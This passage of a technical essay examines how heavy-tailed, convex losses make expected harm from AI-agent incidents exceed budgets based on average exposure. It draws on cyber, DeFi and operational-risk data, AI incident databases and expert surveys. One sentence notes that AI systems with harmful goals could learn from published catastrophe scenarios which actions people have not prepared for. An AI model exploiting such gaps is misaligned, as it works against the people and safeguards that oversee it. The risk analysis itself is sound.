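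A less convex loss function can also make the expected loss infinite, but only at a lower tail index. With α at 1.5, a loss of x^1.2 gives a gap ratio of 1.34, a loss of x^1.4 gives 3.2, and at x^1.5 the expected loss becomes infinite. Hallegatte's simulations of disasters implied an exponent of about 1.6 over part of their range. If harm grew with that exponent without limit, any tail index up to 1.6 would make the expected loss infinite.

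A concave loss function gives harm a lighter tail than incident size. If incident sizes have a tail index of 0.7 and harm grows with the square root of size, harm has a tail index of 1.4 and a finite mean. Average exposure is then infinite even though expected loss is finite, so a budget based on average exposure would rule out the activity altogether.

### Why the variance formula fails

With heavy tails, the variance formula for the gap (half the curvature at the mean times the variance) can fail in either direction.

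The formula can overstate or understate the gap, because most of the expected loss comes from incidents far from the mean, where the formula's parabola no longer resembles the loss curve. For the loss x^1.2 with α = 1.5, the variance is infinite, so the formula gives an infinite gap, but the true gap ratio is only 1.34. For the loss x³ with α = 2.5, the variance is 2.2 and the formula gives a plausible gap ratio of 3.4, but the true expected loss is infinite.

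Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017), in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*, prove a limit on the gap that doesn't rely on a parabola. Write μ for the mean. Their upper bound is

|E[f(X)] − f(μ)| ≤ M × (E|X − μ|^a + E|X − μ|^n)

It has three conditions:

- The loss f must stay finite over any limited range of sizes.
- Near the mean, f(x) must approach f(μ) at least as fast as |x − μ|^a approaches zero.
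- At large sizes, f must grow no faster than x^n, where n is at least a.

The constant M depends on the loss function f and the mean, but not on the rest of the distribution, and f needn't be convex. For the quadratic loss, subtracting the tangent line at the mean leaves the gap unchanged. After this subtraction, a and n are both 2, M is ½, and the bound equals the variance, which is the exact gap.

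The bound is useful only if the average of |X − μ|^n is finite, which for a Pareto distribution requires α above n. Gao and colleagues show that no lower power can replace n in general, so a budget-setter cannot rely on something easier to estimate, such as the average distance from the mean. Their proof uses a quantity that nearly always equals its mean, but with a small probability p lies a distance d above or below it. The average distance is then pd, and the gap under a quadratic loss is pd². If d is 1,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, the average distance is 1 and the gap is 1,000. Raising d to a million and lowering p to 1 in a million leaves the average distance at 1 but increases the gap to a million.

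Their lower bound requires weaker assumptions. For the quadratic loss, it equals the square of the average distance from the mean. When α is 1.5, that distance is about 2.3, so the gap is at least 5.3, compared with a loss at the mean of 9. The gap ratio is therefore at least 1.6 even though the variance is infinite, and the true ratio may be much higher.

### A cap on the size of an incident

Real incidents have a maximum size. A thief can't steal more money than the agent can reach, and an agent can't expose more accounts than exist. Such a cap makes the expected loss finite even where it would otherwise be infinite, but the size of the expected loss then depends on where the cap lies.

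Let α be 1.5 and the minimum size 1, and count any incident that would exceed the cap c as having size c. Then

Average size = 3 − 2/√c

Expected squared size = 4√c − 3

With a cap of 10,000, the average size is 2.98 and the expected squared size is 397, which gives a gap ratio of about 45. Raising the cap to 1,000,000 increases the average only slightly, to 2.998, but increases the expected squared size to 3,997 and the gap ratio to about 445.

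Only one incident in a million is larger than 10,000, so operators would see almost the same incidents under either cap. Yet under the higher cap, incidents larger than 10,000 account for over 90% of the expected loss. A budget based on average exposure is the same in both cases. An estimate of expected loss has to start with the size of the largest possible incident, which nobody can determine by averaging past incidents.

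Harm is also unlikely to grow quadratically across six orders of magnitude. If it levels off before incidents reach the cap, the point where it levels off matters more than the cap.

### A year with many incidents

A fleet usually has more than one incident a year, and their sizes partly average out. Suppose incidents occur independently, their number N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and their sizes are independent of each other and of N. Statisticians call the yearly total T a compound Poisson variable. Its mean and variance are

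E[T] = λ × E[X]

Var(T) = λ × E[X²]

The variance contains the average squared size because both the occurrence of an incident and its size are uncertain. Under a quadratic loss of the yearly total,

Yearly gap ratio = 1 + R/λ

where R is the gap ratio for a single incident. If all incidents have the same size, R is 1, and 100 incidents a year give the ratio of 1.01 found earlier for independent failures. The table shows what heavier tails do at the same average of 100 incidents. Each cell gives the figure for a cap of 10,000 and then for a cap of 1,000,000.

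| Tail index | Average size | Gap ratio, one incident | Gap ratio, yearly total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.67 / 1.67 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 1.02 / 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 / 2.998 | 45 / 445 | 1.4 / 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 50 / 208 | 96 / 2,240 | 2.0 / 23 |

At a tail index of 2.5, the cap is irrelevant and the gap nearly disappears over a hundred incidents. At 1.5, the gap remains, and its size depends on the cap. At 0.7, the average also depends on the cap, so even if losses simply add up, the budget would be four times as large under the higher cap as under the lower one.

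In the middle row, an incident above 10,000 happens about once in 10,000 years. Two fleets that differ only in their caps would therefore have identical records in 99 centuries out of 100, even though one has nearly four times the expected yearly loss of the other.

How far losses average out depends on the number of incidents, not the number of deployments. If the fleet grows from a million to 100 million deployments at the same failure rate, it has 10,000 incidents a year, and the ratios at an index of 1.5 fall to 1.004 under the lower cap and 1.04 under the higher one. If the operator also makes each deployment a hundred times as reliable, the fleet still has 100 incidents a year and the ratios stay at 1.4 and 5.4. Lowering the yearly ratio to 1.1 would require about 450 incidents a year under the lower cap and 4,450 under the higher one.

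In this calculation, a fault shared across deployments counts as one very large incident. Counting each affected deployment separately would overstate how much losses average out.

### Measured tails of operational and cyber losses

Banks and insurers have measured tail indices for losses that resemble AI incidents, and three recent sources cover most of what is known. Chen and Wang survey estimates from many fields. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber events that hit several companies at once. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) covers decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain lend, trade and hold money without a bank.

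| Losses | Estimated tail index | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational losses of banks, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Companies hit by one cyber event | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| DeFi lending, exchanges, yield products and stablecoins | 1.3 to 1.6 | Bundi |
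| DeFi bridges between blockchains | 0.5 | Bundi |

Every figure in the table is below 2, so each would give an infinite expected loss under an uncapped quadratic loss. Many are below 1, where even the average incident size is infinite.

The operational figures come from *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), which used more than 47,000 losses reported by 89 banks. Operational losses are those from failed processes, people and systems, plus outside events such as fraud. Six of the eight business lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) treats an infinite mean as typical for cyber losses. It also found that sorting cyber events into types barely improved forecasts of the size of the next loss, though it did help to forecast the number of losses. An operator with few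 incidents may therefore do better to fit one size distribution to all of them than a separate one to each type.

Two methods are standard for estimating the tail index. The Hill method takes the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%, and measures how far they exceed the smallest loss in that group. If their geometric average is 2.7 times that smallest loss, the estimated index is 1. If it is 4.5 times, the index is about 0.67. The other method fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. Both estimates depend on where the analyst sets the start of the tail. Chen and Wang warn that some data sets never give a stable Hill estimate, and that dependence between losses over time can distort it. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* calls such estimates "notoriously unstable" and uses them only to decide whether a tail is heavy.

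Henderson and colleagues started with cyber insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. A language model labelled each claim as a one-off or as part of a wider event, and the researchers found 4 errors when they checked 600 of the labels by hand. The labelling produced more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims. Four of the events caused around a billion dollars or more in economic losses, including the CrowdStrike outage and the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

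The researchers measured an event's size by its number of victims, weighted to correct for differences in the number of claims per year. Insurance payouts would have been a poor measure because deductibles and policy limits cut off both ends of the range. The fitted power law has an index of 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. To test the fit, the researchers simulated data sets from this power law and refitted each one. About 52% fitted worse than the real data, well above the 10% they required to call a power law plausible.

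The pure power law is plausible, but a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fitted slightly better on average, as did a power law that falls off faster at the largest sizes. Neither difference was significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. It implies an event 100 times the size of MOVEit every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years, so the true frequency is very uncertain.

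The number of victims is also an imperfect measure of harm. CrowdStrike caused the largest reported economic loss of the four but ranked third by victims. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, and they note that companies switched off their computers once they heard about the NotPetya attack of 2017. If total loss grew only as the 0.7th power of the number of victims, which is modest concavity, the tail index for losses would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06. Because that is above 1, mean loss would be finite.

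Bundi merged seven public lists of DeFi incidents, removed duplicates and kept 1,075 incidents from February 2020 to May 2026, totaling $9.45 billion in losses. Large thefts are hard to hide because blockchain transactions are public, but small or privately settled incidents are probably missing from the data. The losses come from faulty code, stolen credentials, manipulated prices and dishonest insiders. Several of these causes could also affect AI agents that handle money.

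Each sector's tail estimate is based on only 20 to 51 large losses. For bridges, the 95% interval for the tail index runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite or infinite. In lending, removing the single largest loss raises the estimated index from 1.3 to 2.9. For a pure Pareto distribution under the quadratic loss, the gap ratio is infinite at an index of 1.3 and about 1.4 at an index of 2.9.

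Bundi also compared the fitted tails with lognormal ones and found a statistical tie in every sector. A lognormal distribution has a finite expected loss under any power x^b, but the case for a substantial gap depends only on the convex loss, not on a true power law. Under the quadratic loss, the gap ratio of a single lognormal incident is the square of the ratio of its mean to its median. In the DeFi data, the mean loss was $8.8 million and the median $0.5 million. If one lognormal distribution described all the losses, the ratio for a single incident would be about 310, and at the observed rate of some 170 incidents a year the yearly ratio would be about 2.8.

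The number of DeFi incidents per month varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, with a variance about 3.3 times the mean. This extra variation makes little difference when incident sizes vary so much. For 100 incidents a year with an index of 1.5 and a cap of 10,000, the same excess variance in the yearly number of incidents would raise the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.47.

The cap on losses mattered far more. Bundi calculated the yearly loss that each sector would exceed only once in a thousand years, capping each simulated loss at the money held in the sector's largest protocol. For bridges, this loss was 32.5% of all the money held in the sector. Without the cap, it was 673 times the sector's total, which is impossible. For lending, where the estimated mean was finite, removing the cap raised the figure only from 18% to 22%. In the heaviest-tailed sectors, then, the estimate depended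 mostly on the amount at risk and very little on the fitted curve. Chen and Wang argue more generally that bounding an infinite-mean model can give varying or misleading results. They still defend using infinite-mean models when the amount of money is finite, because these models often fit the data better.

### When spreading the risk increases it

Splitting exposure among independent systems normally reduces the chance of an extreme loss. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) derives this benefit from Jensen's inequality. Suppose an operator either splits a job equally among ten systems or gives all of it to one chosen at random. The split loss equals the concentrated loss averaged over the random choice, so splitting never raises the expected value of any convex function of the loss.

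That comparison says nothing useful when the mean is infinite, because both expected losses are then infinite. What happens to the chance of a very large loss x is easy to work out. Each of the ten systems causes a tenth of the loss it would have caused with the whole job. For very large x, the total usually exceeds x because one system does so by itself, which requires its unscaled loss to exceed 10x. There are ten chances of this, so the probability is about

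10 × (10x)^(−α) = 10^(1−α) × x^(−α)

Splitting the job cuts the chance of a very large loss to about a third when α is 1.5, but doubles it when α is 0.7.

In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove a much stronger result for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or below. Splitting raises the chance of exceeding every threshold above the minimum loss. With an index of exactly 1 and two systems, the chance of a loss above 10 rises from 10% to about 11.5%. Splitting makes losses smaller but more frequent, and with tails this heavy the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size. The result also holds for losses that occur only after a rare trigger, whether or not the systems share it, as long as the average chance of a trigger stays the same.

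If the mean is finite, splitting can't make every threshold easier to exceed, because that would raise the mean, and splitting leaves the mean unchanged.

Even when incident sizes have a finite mean, spreading risk across systems can make large total losses more likely if harm is a convex function of size. Ibragimov and Walden show in *Portfolio diversification under local and moderate deviations from power laws* that spreading convex functions of heavy-tailed risks increases total risk if those functions have infinite expectations. For example, incidents with a tail index of 1.5 have a finite average size. If each system's harm is the square of its incident size, harm has a tail index of 0.75 and therefore an infinite mean, so dividing it among several independent systems makes large totals more likely.

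Capping losses limits this effect but does not remove it. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares more and less even splits when each loss has an upper limit. With a cap of 10,000, an even split between two systems is at least as likely as a 90:10 split to exceed any threshold from the minimum up to 1,000. Near the cap, splitting exposure evenly makes exceeding a threshold less likely. With an index of 1, a single system has a 1 in 6,000 chance of a loss above 6,000. Two systems with half the exposure each can exceed that total only if both have a loss above 2,000 before halving, which has a chance of at most 1 in 4 million.

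This result holds only for thresholds up to the cap multiplied by the smallest share, so the range of thresholds shrinks as the number of systems grows. With a cap of 1,000,000 and a million equal shares, the range is empty. *The Limits of Diversification When Losses May Be Large* likewise finds that the necessary range of losses depends on the number of risks and the heaviness of their tails. The infinite-mean result is therefore more relevant to a choice between one provider and three than to a fleet of a million small, independent deployments. Even for three providers, it concerns the chance of exceeding a moderate threshold. A cap makes all the means finite, so Vincent's argument applies again and splitting can't raise the expected convex loss.

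### Do capability jumps produce heavy tails?

The measurements above come from banks, insurers and blockchains. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to explain theoretically why harm from AI might also have a heavy tail. In the model, a control parameter such as computing power, autonomy or attack intensity fluctuates at random. The system stays in a safe state and does no harm until the parameter exceeds a critical value. It then moves to a new state, and the harm depends on how extreme that state is.

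Perrier's theorem equates the chance that harm exceeds a large amount y with the chance that the parameter exceeds its critical value by some margin, and assumes that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. This can't hold if harm is finite. If the parameter has a 1% chance of crossing the critical value, the theorem implies that the chance of harm exceeding y approaches 1% as y grows without limit, which would require infinite harm in practically every crossing.

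In the paper's worked example, however, a standard model of sudden change called a fold, the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. It starts from zero, so harm doesn't jump at the threshold, and more extreme harm requires a larger margin, not a smaller one. If harm is the square of the state, it is proportional to the distance past the critical value. A parameter with a bell-curve distribution then gives harm with a thin tail, and a heavy-tailed parameter gives harm with the same tail index. Perrier does say that the result needs a suitable tail in the parameter's distribution, but then the heavy tail is an assumption of the model rather than a result of the threshold.

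If harm were 1 divided by the distance past the critical value, almost any smooth distribution of the parameter would produce a heavy tail. Harm above 1,000 would require the parameter to land within 0.001 above the critical value, and harm above 10,000 would require it to land within 0.0001, which is about a tenth as likely. The tail index is therefore 1, as in Chen and Wang's example of a random number's reciprocal. But harm would be greatest just past the critical value and would then decline as the parameter increased. That is an odd description of growing capability or more intense attacks, and Perrier offers no data to support it.

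The spread of failures from one agent to another is a more convincing mechanism. When each failing agent causes on average exactly one other to fail, cascade sizes follow a power law with an index of ½, a standard result about branching processes. At an average of 0.9, cascade sizes follow roughly the same power law up to about 200 agents, and larger cascades become rapidly rarer. An operator who keeps the average well below 1 therefore also limits the tail, at least for incidents whose size depends on how many agents they reach.

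## What AI incident records reveal about the tail

The tail indices used so far come from banks, insurers and blockchains. Estimating the Jensen gap for AI would ideally rely on a tail measured from AI incidents, but the existing records can't yet give a tail index or a failure correlation, partly because most of them don't measure harm in numbers. Even a perfect record would usually understate expected loss, because the incidents that contribute most to it are often too rare to have been recorded.

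### Why past averages usually fall short

Suppose incident sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2.2, and an incident's harm is the square of its size. The average size is 1.83, and the harm at that size is 3.4. The expected harm is 11, so the gap ratio is about 3.3. The table shows how much the largest incidents contribute and how likely a record of 1,000 incidents is to contain none of them.

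| Largest incidents | Share of total size | Share of expected harm | Chance that the record has none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 66% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 53% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 43% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 28% | 99.9% |

One in 1,000 incidents is above size 23. These incidents barely affect the average size, but they account for more than half of the expected harm. An analyst whose record contains none of them would find an average harm of about 5 instead of 11.

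Even a record that contains one or two of them usually gives too low an average. About nine in ten possible records of 1,000 incidents give an average harm below the true figure, and the median record gives about 6. Records of a million incidents would raise the median only to about 8.4. The sample average is unbiased, because a few records contain an enormous incident and overshoot by enough to balance the rest. But an operator has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

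The convex loss makes this much worse because it squares incident sizes, which halves the tail index from 2.2 to 1.1. When a quantity has a tail index a between 1 and 2, the share of long records whose average is too low approaches 1/a, which is about 91% for these losses. The sizes themselves have an index above 2, so their average is too low only slightly more than half the time and is usually within about 5% of the true value. The same 1,000 incidents can therefore give a good estimate of average exposure but a very poor estimate of expected loss.

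If the tail index of the harm is 1 or below, the true mean is infinite, and more data doesn't help estimate it. Chen and Wang point out that sample averages don't converge in this case.

An analyst can instead fit a tail index and calculate the expected harm from it. With 1,000 incidents that follow an exact Pareto distribution, the 95% interval for the index would run from about 2.06 to 2.34, which gives an expected harm between 7 and 32. If only the largest 50 incidents follow the power law, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.8, and the expected harm is infinite over much of that range.

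### The shadow mean

A correction exists for quantities that look as if they have an infinite mean but can't exceed some very high limit, such as deaths in a war. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, start by transforming the data to remove the limit. If L is the smallest size that counts and H is the largest possible, each size y becomes

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

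For sizes far below H, z is almost the same as y. As y approaches H, z grows without limit, so it can follow a power law without an upper cutoff. The analyst fits a tail to the z values, converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculates its mean, called the "shadow mean". It includes sizes that nobody has observed yet, so it is usually higher than the average of the recorded sizes.

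*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports that, for wars with more than 145,000 deaths, the corrected standard deviation of deaths was about three times the recorded one. This makes the corrected variance about nine times as large. Since the Jensen gap under a quadratic loss is proportional to the variance, an estimate based only on recorded deaths would be about a ninth of the corrected gap. According to the study, however, standard deviations are unreliable when tails are this heavy.

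The result depends heavily on H, just as the earlier averages depended on the cap. With a fitted index of 0.7 and an L of 1, the shadow mean is about 45 if H is 10,000 and about 186 if H is 1,000,000. Past incidents would rarely show which limit is right.

An upper limit on losses is fairly easy to choose for pandemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population, since no disease can kill more people than that. For an AI agent that makes payments, the limit is the money it can reach. A limit is much harder to set for an agent that could disrupt a power grid. The method also requires a list of large incidents with their sizes, which nobody has for AI in general.

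### News coverage as a measure of size

One AI data set does have a fitted exponent, about 2.53, for the heavy tail in the number of reports per incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) filtered 683 million news items and other records, and grouped about 265,000 reports into 54,386 AI incidents. The average incident had 4.87 reports, and nearly 30% had only one.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which exponent this is. If it is the tail index, a quadratic function of the number of reports would have a gap ratio of about 1.75. But analysts often quote the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index. If this is that exponent, the tail index is 1.53, and the gap ratio would be infinite for an uncapped power law.

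Either way, the exponent describes media attention, not harm. If the number of reports grows with the square root of harm, the tail index for harm is half the index for reports, so 2.53 would become about 1.27. If reports grow with the square of harm, the index would double to about 5.1. Nobody has measured which relationship is more accurate, and it probably differs between a celebrity deepfake and a leaked database.

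The tail also depends on how the software grouped the reports. It compared each report with the 150 most similar by full text and the 150 most similar by event details, and the largest incident has 151 reports. This limit may have left reports out of the most heavily covered incidents. A report joined an incident only if the software matched it with every report already there. In a test on 351 known incidents, this rule produced 476 incidents. A looser rule had grouped more than 260,000 reports into one incident.

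### Severity ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the harm from each incident from 0 to 5 in ten categories, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

These ratings rank incidents but don't show how much worse a 5 is than a 4, and the tail index depends on that. Suppose 100 incidents are rated 4 or 5, and 10 of them are rated 5. If the smallest loss that earns a 5 is ten times the smallest that earns a 4, the tail index is 1. If it is a hundred times, the index is 0.5, and if it is three times, the index is 2.1. So the same counts are compatible with both an infinite average loss and a finite expected quadratic loss.

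Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the order of the ratings and the number of incidents at each level. They rank the ten kinds of harm by how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five positive levels. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it, which counts as concentration. It also has the lowest score for direct severity, so its high rank isn't evidence of a heavy tail. Giudici and colleagues say that a high value on their index doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

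*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did attach numbers to severity levels. It covers 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and weights negligible incidents at 1, minor ones at 3, substantial ones at 10 and severe ones at 50. Thirty-three incidents were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% fell into the lowest two levels. If we treat the weights as sizes and harm as the square of size, the gap ratio is about 1.6.

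However, the ratings seem to reflect national security or social impact more than physical injury. The fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 don't count as severe, while allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software count as substantial. Giving the two fatal crashes a weight of 50 raises the gap ratio from 1.6 to about 5.6. Even if every rating were right, finding no severe incidents among 75 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true severe share of up to 4%.

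### Whether incidents cluster

A record of incident counts can in principle say something about shared causes. The variance formula for N deployments implies that, in a large fleet of constant size with rare failures,

rho/p ≈ (variance − mean)/mean²

where the mean and variance are those of the number of failures in each period. Under the quadratic loss, this is also the amount by which a large fleet's gap ratio exceeds 1. An operator can therefore estimate the ratio without knowing N, p or rho separately.

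The autonomous-vehicle incidents averaged 0.62 a month with a variance of 0.75. Taken literally, that would make the expected loss 34% higher than the loss at average exposure. But Abraham and colleagues found that a Poisson distribution, which would make the difference zero, fits the counts about equally well. The number of vehicles on the road also grew roughly a hundredfold over the period, and growth adds variance even without any shared cause.

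A bigger problem is that the database counts events, not failed deployments. When the San Francisco power cut stalled many Waymo cars at once, an editor could reasonably have listed it as one incident. This hides the joint failures that rho is supposed to measure. Counting news reports has the opposite effect, because one dramatic crash produces many reports. In the analysis by report date, the variance was at least 12 times the mean.

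RiskNet records the AI system and the cause of each incident, and the MIT tracker lists the alleged developer, so researchers could look for incidents with a common origin. But neither data set records how many deployments didn't fail. Without that number, researchers can't calculate how often two deployments fail together compared with how often each fails alone.

### What goes unreported

Media-based records can rarely be checked against complete counts, but California makes this possible for autonomous vehicles because companies testing them there must report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database listed at most four. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. After the robotaxi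 company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the media-based series rose because coverage of the company surged.

According to Abraham and colleagues, the database underrepresents minor events and overrepresents high-profile ones. This needn't bias the tail index if the list of large incidents is complete, but it can greatly exaggerate the gap ratio. Suppose a fleet has 100 incidents a year, with sizes that again follow the Pareto distribution with an index of 2.2. A database that lists only incidents of size 10 or more omits 99.4% of them and 94% of their total size, but only 37% of their total squared size. Someone who used the database would calculate a yearly gap ratio of about 6.2 instead of the true 1.03.

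Large incidents missing from the databases have the opposite effect. A company might settle privately with its customers, or never discover that an AI agent caused the loss. The direction of the overall error is therefore unclear. For AI incidents in general, there is no mandatory record like California's to compare the databases with.

### Scenarios in place of records

The incidents that matter most may not have happened yet, but people can try to imagine them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular cycle for this. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and leaving it in New York subway cars. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the event's likelihood and cost. The organisers add the result to the estimates from past events and commission another story. The US government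 already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues add up the losses with a compound Poisson model, like the one used earlier for a year with many incidents. Each imagined event raises both the mean and the variance of the yearly loss, and an analyst who looks only at past events misses both increases.

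The earlier fleet had a 1% yearly chance of a fault that hits 5,000 deployments. Including that fault as a scenario raises the estimated loss from about 25 units to about 2,600. If the underwriters put its chance at 0.1% instead, the estimate is about 280. In both cases, nearly all of the expected loss comes from the fault, and nobody can check its probability against data.

Errors in the estimated size don't cancel out either. Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters whose errors average zero. Their expected loss is still correct if losses simply add up, but not if the loss is quadratic. If the underwriters are equally likely to say 2,500 or 7,500 when the true size is 5,000, their average estimate of the squared size is 25% too high.

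The model also fits heavy tails poorly. Its proofs assume that losses have a moment-generating function, which requires the probability of extreme losses to fall at least exponentially. In a Pareto distribution, that probability falls more slowly, so the function doesn't exist. The formulas for the mean and variance still work when both are finite, but with the tail indices measured for cyber losses, the mean and variance would often be infinite. The model also treats catastrophes as independent, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may occur in series or trigger one another.

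Carpenter and colleagues also consider that dramatic stories could inflate estimates. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is meant to help, since an underwriter can give a far-fetched story a very low probability. AI systems with harmful goals could also learn from published scenarios which actions people have not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues give no numerical estimates for AI.

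### Expert estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts who assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

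If governments and companies add no new safeguards for AI, the experts' average probability of catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It is highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). In the list of the five most severe risks, competition between developers or states is next, at 16.6%. The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also covers a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards, in which five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay above 5%.

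These estimates show that many experts expect a substantial tail, but the estimates don't determine its shape. The top level has no upper limit, so a million deaths and a billion deaths both count as catastrophic. If harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, the second is a million times as bad. The financial threshold of $100 billion is much less extreme, slightly below the $107 billion in direct losses in Hallegatte's simulation of Hurricane Katrina. In Saeri and colleagues' description of the scale, the next level down ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

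The survey doesn't show how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the expected number of catastrophes is 1.8, whether or not the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 85% if they are independent, but only 10% if one event would trigger all 18. Adding up the probabilities could also count the same event twice, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

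Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Averaging can also obscure disagreement that affects the estimate over longer periods. If every expert gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe per five years, and the risk stayed constant, the chance over 25 years would be about 70%. If half the experts said 3% and half said 40%, the average chance would still be 21.5% over five years, but about 53% over 25.

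## Budget rules that count more than the average

Two of the fleets described above each have a million deployments and average 100 failures a year. One has only independent failures, and the other has a 1% yearly chance of a shared fault that takes down 5,000 deployments. A budget based on average exposure gives both fleets the same score, but other rules give them different scores.

The last column of the table shows the largest size at which the second fleet would score no worse than the first, if the fault always hits 0.5% of the fleet.

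| What the budget limits | Independent failures | Shared fault | Size at which the second fleet matches the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected quadratic loss | 101 | 2,576 | 198,000 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 130 | 1,593 | 81,500 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | 127 | 5,050 | 25,000 |
| Frequency × size², at the worst accident size | 100 | 250,000 | 20,000 |

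All four alternatives rank the fleets in the same order, but the strictest allows only a tenth as many deployments as the most lenient.

### A limit on expected loss

The most direct remedy is to limit E[f(S)] itself. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommended minimising the expected harm from accidents, with harm measured by whatever function the decision-maker thinks right.

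To apply this rule, an operator needs a loss function and a list of shared faults, with the chance and reach of each. Without a measured loss function, the operator would have to try several. The result depends heavily on this choice. If harm is a plain sum, for example, both fleets have an expected loss of 100 units and the second does not need to shrink.

The rule also doesn't account for how losses are spread over the years. A fleet that lost 2,576 units every year would get the same score as the shared-fault fleet, although an operator can plan for a steady loss.

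With heavy-tailed incidents the expected loss can be infinite, and then no fleet passes, however small, unless the operator sets a maximum incident size.

### The mean plus three standard deviations

This rule comes from Dutch flood protection. A report for the Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences, Vrijling (1985), *Enkele gedachten aangaande een aanvaardbaar risiconiveau in Nederland*, set out two ways to find an acceptable level of risk. One is economic and starts from expected damage, and the other starts from accident statistics. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule that the committee proposed on the basis of the statistics:

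E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100β

N is the number of deaths per year nationwide from one kind of activity, and σ(N) is its standard deviation. The weight k expresses aversion to large accidents and has a proposed value of 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the risk is and who benefits from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory. The national limit is therefore 10 for floods and 1 for factories.

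TU Delft compares two systems that each average 0.01 deaths a year. One has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, though the chapter prints 0.0099 for the first, which is the variance. With k at 3, the scores are 0.31 and 3.01, so the second system scores roughly ten times worse.

The proposal assumes that past accident rates show what society finds acceptable. That is questionable even for dikes, since people may have tolerated a risk because nobody offered them a safer alternative. AI agents have hardly any accident history from which to infer such a preference.

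A regulator can't apply a national limit directly to one factory. Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben (1998), in *Acceptable risk as a basis for design*, presented a way to translate it. Suppose there are A independent sites, each with a yearly chance P of an accident that kills n people. For rare, large accidents, the standard deviation of the national total is about n√(AP), and the mean is small by comparison. The rule then requires

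k × n × √(AP) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for P gives

P ≤ C/n², where C = (100β/(k√A))²

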